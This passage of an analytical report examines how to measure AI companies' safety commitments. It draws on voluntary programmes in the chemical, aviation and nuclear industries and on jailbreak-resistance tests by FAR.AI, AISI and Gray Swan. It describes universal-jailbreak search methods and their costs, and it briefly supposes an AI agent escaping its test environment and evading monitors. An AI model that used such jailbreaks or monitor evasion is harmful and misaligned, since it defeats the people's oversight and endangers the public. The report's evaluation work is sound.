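Nobody can observe the 5%. Researchers can instead compare companies that made a commitment with companies that did not, as economists did for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program. But companies choose whether to sign, and a company that cares more about safety may be both more likely to sign and less likely to have incidents, whether or not it signs.

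*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to judge how serious this problem is. If one group has RR times the risk of the other, a hidden difference between them can explain the whole gap only if its links to both group membership and incidents are at least as strong as

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If non-signers have twice the incident rate of signers, the formula gives 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A small safety budget, for example, could explain the gap if it made a company 3.4 times as likely not to sign and 3.4 times as likely to have an incident. That seems quite possible, given how much AI companies differ.

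Displacement makes such comparisons worse. Two companies might have 100 misusers each. If one signs a commitment and blocks 50 of its own, who all move to the other, the signer then has a third as many misusers as its rival. That looks like a great success, but there are still 200 misusers in total.

Testers can get closer to the counterfactual in the laboratory by running the same attacks on the same model with its safeguards on and off. The difference in results is the effect of the safeguards on those attacks. These tests don't show whether the company built the safeguards because of its commitment. It might have built them anyway to avoid lawsuits or reassure customers, so a full case for the commitment also needs evidence about how the company made its decisions.

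### When the count becomes a target

All of this assumes that the company isn't trying to influence the count. If it is, Goodhart's law applies. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for a remark he made about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose a company had 200 serious misuse cases last year and its reviewers caught half of them, giving a count of 100. The board now offers the head of safety a bonus if the count drops below 60. She moves most of the reviewers to other work, which is easy to justify because nearly all the conversations they read are harmless. Misuse rises to 250 cases, but the remaining reviewers catch only 20% of them. The count falls to 50, and she gets her bonus without anyone having lied, even though actual misuse has risen by a quarter.

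*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The bonus is an example of the strong form. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and that the danger is greater when this gap is heavy-tailed. This is a problem for incident counts, because a case that the reviewers miss could be trivial or catastrophic.

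American hospitals provide a similar example. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals where too many patients suffer certain avoidable harms, such as infections. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* reports that these harms fell from 99 to 86 per 1,000 discharges between 2014 and 2017. But the studies it reviews found that deaths within 30 days did not decline, and that the harms Medicare penalized improved no more than those it did not penalize. This shows that a falling count can be poor evidence that a policy worked when payments depend on the count, though it doesn't prove that hospitals looked less hard for harms.

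Rankings can mislead even when every company behaves honestly. The company with the fewest incidents in a given year is probably both good at safety and lucky, so its count is likely to rise the next year. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the general version of this problem regressional Goodhart.

A company can protect a count from some of this pressure by letting an outsider decide how many conversations its reviewers read. It can also reward staff for finding problems, though a rising count would then need equally careful interpretation.

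### Four questions for any indicator

An indicator that works badly for one of these questions can still be worth having, as long as people don't use it to answer that question.

1. Does it track the harm? Someone should have a reason, and ideally data, to think that the harm falls when the indicator does. This is hardest to show when the indicator counts small failures and the harm is a rare catastrophe.
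2. Is its denominator known? "Three incidents" could be three in a hundred test runs or three in a hundred million conversations. The denominator should also cover only activity in which the event could have happened, since a billion requests for recipes say nothing about how a model handles requests for nerve agents.
3. Would anyone notice a failure? The best evidence is a measured detection probability, from planted violations or a second, independent search. Otherwise it at least matters who was looking, how hard, and whether they had a reason not to find anything.
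4. Can anyone trace a change to the commitment? That takes a credible estimate of what would have happened without it, and some evidence that the company acted because of its promise.

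## Voluntary safety programmes in other industries

Economists have studied what voluntary pledges achieved in older industries, and they know most about American chemical companies. The government requires chemical plants to report toxic emissions and serious accidents whether or not their owners have signed a pledge, so researchers could compare companies that signed with those that did not.

### Responsible Care and pollution

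After the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the public turned against the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but they set standards for what companies did, not for the results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

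King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register. Plants that handle enough of a listed chemical must report their emissions to it every year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

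The comparison group was every chemical company outside the association. From the start, members tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other companies making similar products. After adjusting for these differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. They also compared each company only with itself, which removes any permanent difference between companies. Members still did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. These results are fairly good evidence that the program did not speed up members' improvement, and weak evidence that it slowed it down.

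Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A typical member could have reported impressive progress from its own figures. But after 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by shifting outside pressure onto companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would count that benefit against the program.

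Because companies choose whether to join, a programme can look better or worse than it is. It can look worse when companies that struggle to cut pollution join, as they may do to get advice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a plant's owner joins but have no direct effect on that plant's pollution. Suppose local politicians force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers can use such memberships to estimate the program's effect. The method fails if Dow also installs the cleaner New Jersey process in Louisiana.

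The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase would offset almost four years of that decline.

The exact figure is less certain than it looks. In an earlier working paper that covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee, apart from increases of 7–9% in air pollution in some versions of the analysis. They also found that the companies that joined were mostly those that struggled to cut pollution, so simple comparisons made the program look worse than it was. Even after they corrected for this, the average member plant did not become cleaner than its counterparts.

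### The same program and accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different answer when they studied accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. The economists counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital, which employers must report to the government. In the raw figures, member plants, whose companies had promised to be safer, had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

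But dangerous companies may have been more likely to join. To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so companies that emitted a lot of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. This share should not affect accidents directly, because burning off fumes before they leave a plant doesn't prevent explosions inside it. With this correction, member plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year and would have had 4.31 without the programme, a reduction of 69%.

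There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%, and the researchers could not distinguish the program's effect on fatal accidents from zero. They also estimate that without the program, member plants would have had 6.7 accidents of the kinds most closely related to the program's codes per 100 plants each year. Their estimate for all accidents is only 4.31, so the two figures cannot both be right. When they matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than 69%.

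Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by comparing each goal's costs and benefits to a company. Closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents, and Responsible Care encouraged it by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and legal costs, and workers have an interest in their own safety. Cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and because the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing from the expense. The economists did not measure these motives directly, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that an AI company's pledge will work better against failures that hurt the company itself than against those that mainly harm other people.

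Responsible Care was also meant to repair the chemical industry's reputation, and it seems to have done so. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the industry set up the programme. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by trying to improve public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem.

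All these results concern the original version of the program. In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring every participant to get certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King and Lenox's research had a direct role in improving the program, according to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

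### A government program with a numerical target

Unlike Responsible Care's pollution code, the 33/50 Program had numerical targets. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1991 and invited companies to help cut national emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. According to the EPA, emissions had halved by 1994, a year early. But the baseline predated the program by three years, so cuts made before any company joined counted toward the target. Companies did not have to set their own targets and faced no penalty for dropping out.

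In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA with 1,908 that had not. The parent companies of all these plants had joined the EPA's voluntary programme. The researchers first modelled which companies and plants would join, then used each plant's predicted chance of joining in place of its actual choice. They found that joining had no statistically significant effect on a plant's emissions.

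The raw figures depend heavily on which companies and plants are in the sample:

| Reduction in the 17 chemicals, 1991–1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All plants of participating companies in the EPA's data | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Someone who saw only the wider EPA data would probably call the program a success. The study sampled only publicly traded companies, and Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that the sample may not be representative. Comparing plants within participating companies could also hide a benefit, because if joining led a company to clean up all its plants, those that made their own commitment would look no better than the rest.

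Other economists have found that 33/50 did reduce emissions, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about whether voluntary programs work. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of such programs and got disappointing results (Environmental Protection, *Study*, 2008). Darnall's explanation is that companies outside a program may set themselves harder goals than it requires. These disagreements persist even though the 33/50 researchers had a numerical target, a fixed list of chemicals and data on thousands of plants.

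### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. By 1:20 the tower had overflowed and the escaping fuel had exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

BP's managers had also relied on a misleading number, the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries. The Board concluded that this rate had given BP a false picture of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. There had been warnings, since accidents at the refinery had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years and much of the equipment was in disrepair. The federal workplace safety agency also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left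 less attention for preventing rare disasters. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 willful violations at the refinery.

At the Board's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. CBS News reported in *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* that the panel found BP had reduced personal injuries but had wrongly taken this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that "people can forget to be afraid" when a company goes a long time without a serious accident.

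Injury rates can mislead about the risk of major accidents because everyday injuries and major accidents have different causes. Handrails and protective clothing prevent many common injuries, but they don't prevent a major accident caused by a faulty level gauge. A company can therefore cut its maintenance budget while its injury rate keeps falling. Data from American chemical plants between 1996 and 2000 show only a weak link between everyday injuries and major accidents.

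The American Chemistry Council, which runs Responsible Care, still advertises that participating companies cut their rate of recordable injuries and illnesses by more than 26% between 2017 and 2025. That reduction is good for their workers, but BP misjudged its own safety by relying on the same kind of figure.

### How aviation and nuclear power use near misses

Near misses can be more informative than minor injuries if they come from the same chain of events as a disaster. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

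Partly because of that crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has paid NASA to run it since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a mistake or a hazard in confidence. NASA is not the regulator and cannot punish anyone. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards, and put reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended license, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

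The system is good at revealing new kinds of failure, but it measures their frequency poorly because reporting is voluntary. A hundred reports of a confusing runway sign show that some pilots find it confusing, but not what fraction of landings it affects.

American commercial reactors have had no core damage since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission would learn very little from counting meltdowns. Through its Accident Sequence Precursor program, the Commission instead reviews inspection findings and events that operators must report, and estimates how likely each near miss was to damage the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong.

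The analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which maps the combinations of failures that could damage the core. They set the probability of everything that actually failed to 1, and keep realistic failure probabilities for the safeguards that were still available. The conditional probability of core damage is then

sum over all remaining routes to core damage of (probability that every remaining safeguard on that route fails)

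Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators does not start. Both events have happened, so each now has a probability of 1. The second generator might have a 5% chance of failing, which is higher than usual because the same fault could affect both machines. If it failed, the operators might have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, which adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 to the probability of core damage. If it worked, the cooling pumps might still fail with a probability of 0.0002, which adds 0.95 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0002. The conditional probability of core damage is therefore about 0.0052, or roughly 1 in 190, even though nothing was damaged.

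The Commission treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. When a safeguard is broken for months but is not needed during that time, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the rate of core damage and multiply that by how long it lasted. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission later estimated the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

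These figures depend on the risk model, which includes only the routes to disaster that engineers have thought of. The failure probabilities for individual parts are more reliable, because pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates.

### How far this applies to AI

The studies of chemical companies used data that companies had to report whether or not they joined a programme. King and Lenox wrote that "in many industries, an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible." AI is currently one of those industries. California requires large developers to report certain serious events, but no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory records each company's safeguard failures every year, along with some measure of exposure.

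There are also too few AI companies to use the same statistical methods. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimate was imprecise even with 23,780 plant-years of data and 304 accidents. Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, the oldest from September 2023, which gives fewer than 40 company-years in total. Researchers can still compare these companies' decisions and results, but they will need evidence about individual decisions to make up for the small sample.

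Chemical plants change slowly, so King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years, and the toxicity of each chemical stayed the same. But a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the same number of safeguard failures may be much more dangerous a year later. Harm from AI is also harder to trace to its source, because a chemical leak starts at a known plant, while someone misusing AI can combine answers from several companies' models.

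The lesson about enforcement probably does carry over. Nuclear operators have a voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute its success relative to Responsible Care partly to the backing of a government regulator. The Institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programs may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who understand the industry well enough to catch a company that is only pretending to comply.

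AI companies could copy aviation's reporting system without first solving the statistical problems, because its main purpose is to spread warnings. An AI version would need a trusted body that is neither a regulator nor a competitor, and protection for engineers who report their own mistakes.

Precursor analysis would be harder to copy. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and a monitor caught it an hour later, an analyst would need to know what other safeguards remained and how likely each was to fail. Companies can estimate some of those probabilities through tests, such as how often a monitor misses a hostile agent. But a model that has learned to evade one monitor may evade the others as well, so multiplying the probabilities as if the safeguards were independent could make the near miss look much safer than it was. There is also no agreed account yet of how such an escape could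 lead to a catastrophe, so companies can describe their near misses in detail but cannot credibly estimate how likely each was to become one.

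## Tests of safeguards against misuse

Testers can measure how well a model's safeguards work before a real attack happens by playing the attacker and using the money or time they need to succeed as an outcome indicator. They mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. They do this because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps, and an ordinary jailbreak might produce only one forbidden answer.

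### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, ranked four companies' flagship models by how cheaply an attacker could break their safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

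The attacks covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers dropped weak ones early. An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of another 24. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on the full set of 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

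| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Expertise made no difference to the count for the two stronger models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

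All the models faced the same attacks within about two weeks, so this comparison avoids the differences in exposure and detection that make incident counts hard to interpret. Reusing the attacks also allows comparison of one company's models over time. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, but none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as the older model or worse.

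### How FAR.AI computes the dollar figures

The researchers calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what they spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok 4.5, that implies total spending of about $3,700.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten slight variations on a single trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first success:

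expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than four. Any survivor gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103. That many are needed to distinguish a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker method and an 80% chance of recognizing the stronger one. If one candidate in ten survives the first stage, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate.

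The two methods can give very different prices. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, the second method gives $206, while FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, apparently from the simple division. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking deserves more trust than any of the prices. The prices include only what the model's provider charges, not the attacker's labor or the risk of losing an account, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

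Neither method works when no attack succeeds, because the estimated cost becomes infinite, so the researchers used the rule of three for those cases. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would try about 333 candidates on average before finding one that works, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200.

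Timm and colleagues describe this as the least an attacker "will have to spend", which is too strong because the figure is an average. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 candidates. At that rate, a pool of 100 million candidates would contain 300,000 working jailbreaks, so many could exist even if a test found none.

The bound is $14,200 wherever random search found nothing, including biology for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It depends on how many attacks the researchers ran. If they had run 10,000 attacks and all had failed, the bound would have been about ten times higher, with no change to the models. So it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either improves from one edition to the next.

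### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how hard a model's safeguards are to break in hours of expert work. By December 2025, its researchers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The main evidence of progress in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a pair of tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method.

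This roughly fortyfold increase is encouraging, but it is based on only two models, which AISI does not name. Part of it could reflect a difference between companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives two other comparisons that show how much the choice of model and topic matters.

| What differs | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart), biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
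| Company, latest models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Type of request, same model | about 10 minutes for other harms | about 5 hours for biological misuse |

AISI's most recent published times for developing jailbreaks concern hacking. In 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, which was released in July. It found some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cited OpenAI's documentation for these results.

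If safeguards against hacking were among those that took ten minutes to break in 2025, six hours is a real improvement. But these figures give no sign that the best-defended models, which used to resist experts for hours, now resist them for weeks.

Outsiders would probably need longer than AISI to get past the safeguards because they lack its access. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some defenses so that testers could examine the others separately. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert.

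Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". He says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have improved. Seven hours for a team in late 2025 may therefore represent more resistance than seven hours for the same team a year earlier. Testers could correct for this by also running their latest attacks on older models, which would show how much of the change came from the safeguards. Still, expert time is a fairly good measure of something companies control. AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, and it attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

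### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and found ways past GPT-5.6's in every round. Updates to the safeguards and AISI's special access may each explain part of the difference. The two groups also used different kinds of attacks. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and left out any that adapt to the model's responses, because running those on so many requests would have been too expensive. AISI's experts can revise an attack after seeing how the model responds. In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

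Passing the leaderboard's test means much less than failing it. FAR.AI calls the test a minimal standard. A model that fails can be broken with widely known techniques that other companies already defend against, while a pass shows only that an attacker would have to go beyond those techniques.

Companies test safeguards with both fixed and adaptive attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test with a fixed set of attacks and another in which automated attackers adjust their strategy over several messages. In the second test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks.

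A failure rate that looks low can be serious under this rule. The security startup Gray Swan tests safeguards with private questions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in a single attempt at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and a company may close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. One success also falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

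Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack anonymous models. In its November 2026 contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. Success rates per message ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. So tests by experts and by ordinary users can both be accurate and still give very different results for the same model. The time experts take to break a model matters more for catastrophic misuse, partly because one skilled person can share a working jailbreak with many unskilled ones.

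### When the grader is wrong

FAR.AI could not have people read every answer, so it used three automated graders and counted an attack as successful on a request only if all three agreed. To check the graders, the researchers labeled 600 responses by hand. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. They missed 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33.3% in biology across models.

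Errors of this size can push an attack below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the graders' misses were spread evenly over all attacks, an attack that worked on every request to Gemini would appear to work on 75.3% of them, barely enough to count. One that worked on 90% would score about 68% and would not count. In biology, even an attack that worked on every request would usually score around 67%.

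The graders' misses are probably not spread evenly, since they confirmed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. The misses may be concentrated in vague or partial answers, which weaker attacks produce more often. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks for Gemini is very likely higher than 18, and the clean results in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence than they look.

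Timm and colleagues argue that grader error does not change the ranking, and they are probably right. They read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks. By the rule of three, the true success rate of attacks against each model could be as high as about 3%, still far below the 75% an attack needs. But without any real jailbreaks, they could not estimate how many the graders miss for the strongest models.

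### Training to the test

A company can improve its result by blocking the particular attacks in a test while leaving similar ones open. Providers already do this to some extent by quickly patching attacks that circulate widely. FAR.AI's researchers expected the exact wording of published attacks to fail for this reason, so they adapted the attacks instead of copying them. FAR.AI also gives the affected companies an unredacted version of its results, which helps them fix real weaknesses but makes the next test easier to predict.

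Drawing attacks at random from a pool of 100 million makes a test harder to game, because a developer that blocked 1,000 combinations one by one would block only a tiny fraction of the pool. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. OpenAI generated half of its fixed attacks with an automated attacker that it had not used in training, which tests whether the model's training also works against unfamiliar attacks.

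The choice of attacks can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. According to the OpenAI system card, the attackers behind its fixed tests were instructed to break earlier models, so those models should be expected to score low. A fairer comparison would include attacks designed against Astra. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the system card also leave out the filters that protect the released product. FAR.AI attacked Sol with its filters running, which may explain why it failed to find a universal jailbreak despite the model's 59% score in OpenAI's test.

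### Counting the cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would top FAR.AI's leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 did so well partly because, when FAR.AI sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, filters blocked all of them before the model answered. Blocking those requests was right, but the leaderboard doesn't measure whether the same filters also block legitimate ones, such as a chemistry student's questions.

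The Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the index, which combines four public tests with one of the firm's own that adds common adversarial techniques to the requests. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Its score is an average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

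If refusals of harmful requests made up two-thirds of a simple average and answers to harmless requests made up the rest, a model that refused everything would score 67. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 85% and answered 100% would also score 90, although it would give harmful answers three times as often (15% against 5%). Anyone using the Index to judge the risk of misuse should therefore look at the refusal rate separately.

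The Index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which makes grading easier but leaves out ambiguous requests. These are common in biology, where the same method may help both a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without separate safety filters, because anyone can download such a model and run it without them.

A company could choose whichever of these tests makes it look best. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations to prevent this. Companies would report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily testers get past the safeguards and how well the model performs after they do.

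The other recommendations address differences that a single score per model hides. The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms, so companies would report on each major version of the product. Requirements would become stricter as a model gives more help with biology, even within one level of a company's framework, and companies would reassess their safeguards when new weaknesses are discovered. Approved scientists could face fewer restrictions in return for closer oversight.

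GovAI's proposal also covers defenses that jailbreak tests mostly ignore, such as checks on who can use a model and monitoring after release. It includes a preliminary sketch of how to combine all the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels would be more useful than a single dollar figure, because $14,200 might deter a curious teenager but would be a trivial expense for a government weapons program. The hard part will be deciding how much strong monitoring should make up for weak refusals.

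### From an answer to an attack

A successful jailbreak may still produce a wrong answer. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was accurate, so a confident recipe that could never work might count as a success. Earlier research found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve. AISI uses a stricter test, which requires universal jailbreaks to extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

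Even an accurate answer helps only someone who can use it. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set of instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result makes it harder to dismiss a jailbreak as harmless text. But participants only had to write the instructions, while an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid getting caught.

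Making a model harder to jailbreak should reduce the number of people who get a usable answer. The size of the reduction depends on how many people try and how persistent they are, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

The biggest problem with judging companies one at a time is displacement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries one model after another until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one whose safeguards fail. FAR.AI has no data on how often this happens, but switching between chatbots takes minutes, and the highest price in its test was more than 200 times the lowest.

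An attacker who is willing to switch models only has to pay the lowest price among those good enough for the task. If Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break, that price would stay at $58 as long as Grok 4.5 could do the job. If SpaceXAI, xAI's successor and the maker of Grok, brought Grok up to Gemini's level, the price would rise to $278. A modest improvement at the weakest company can therefore do more good than a large one at the strongest, but this can't be seen from any single company's score.

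Safeguards on the leading models still matter when those models can do things that others can't. An attacker has to settle for worse help or wait for a less protected model to catch up. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use the time to prepare. The buffer for hacking is short and has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

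Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard because developers can't recall or patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. Users can also cheaply train away a model's refusals and switch off any filters. FAR.AI's first leaderboard covers only closed models, so the lowest actual cost to an attacker may well be below $58.

Another safeguard for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In 2025 AISI described early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills without damaging useful ones, but said it was unclear how well the method would work in practice.

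In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo the protection. The figure to track for such a model is therefore the cost of teaching it the missing skills.

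## Tests of how AI agents behave

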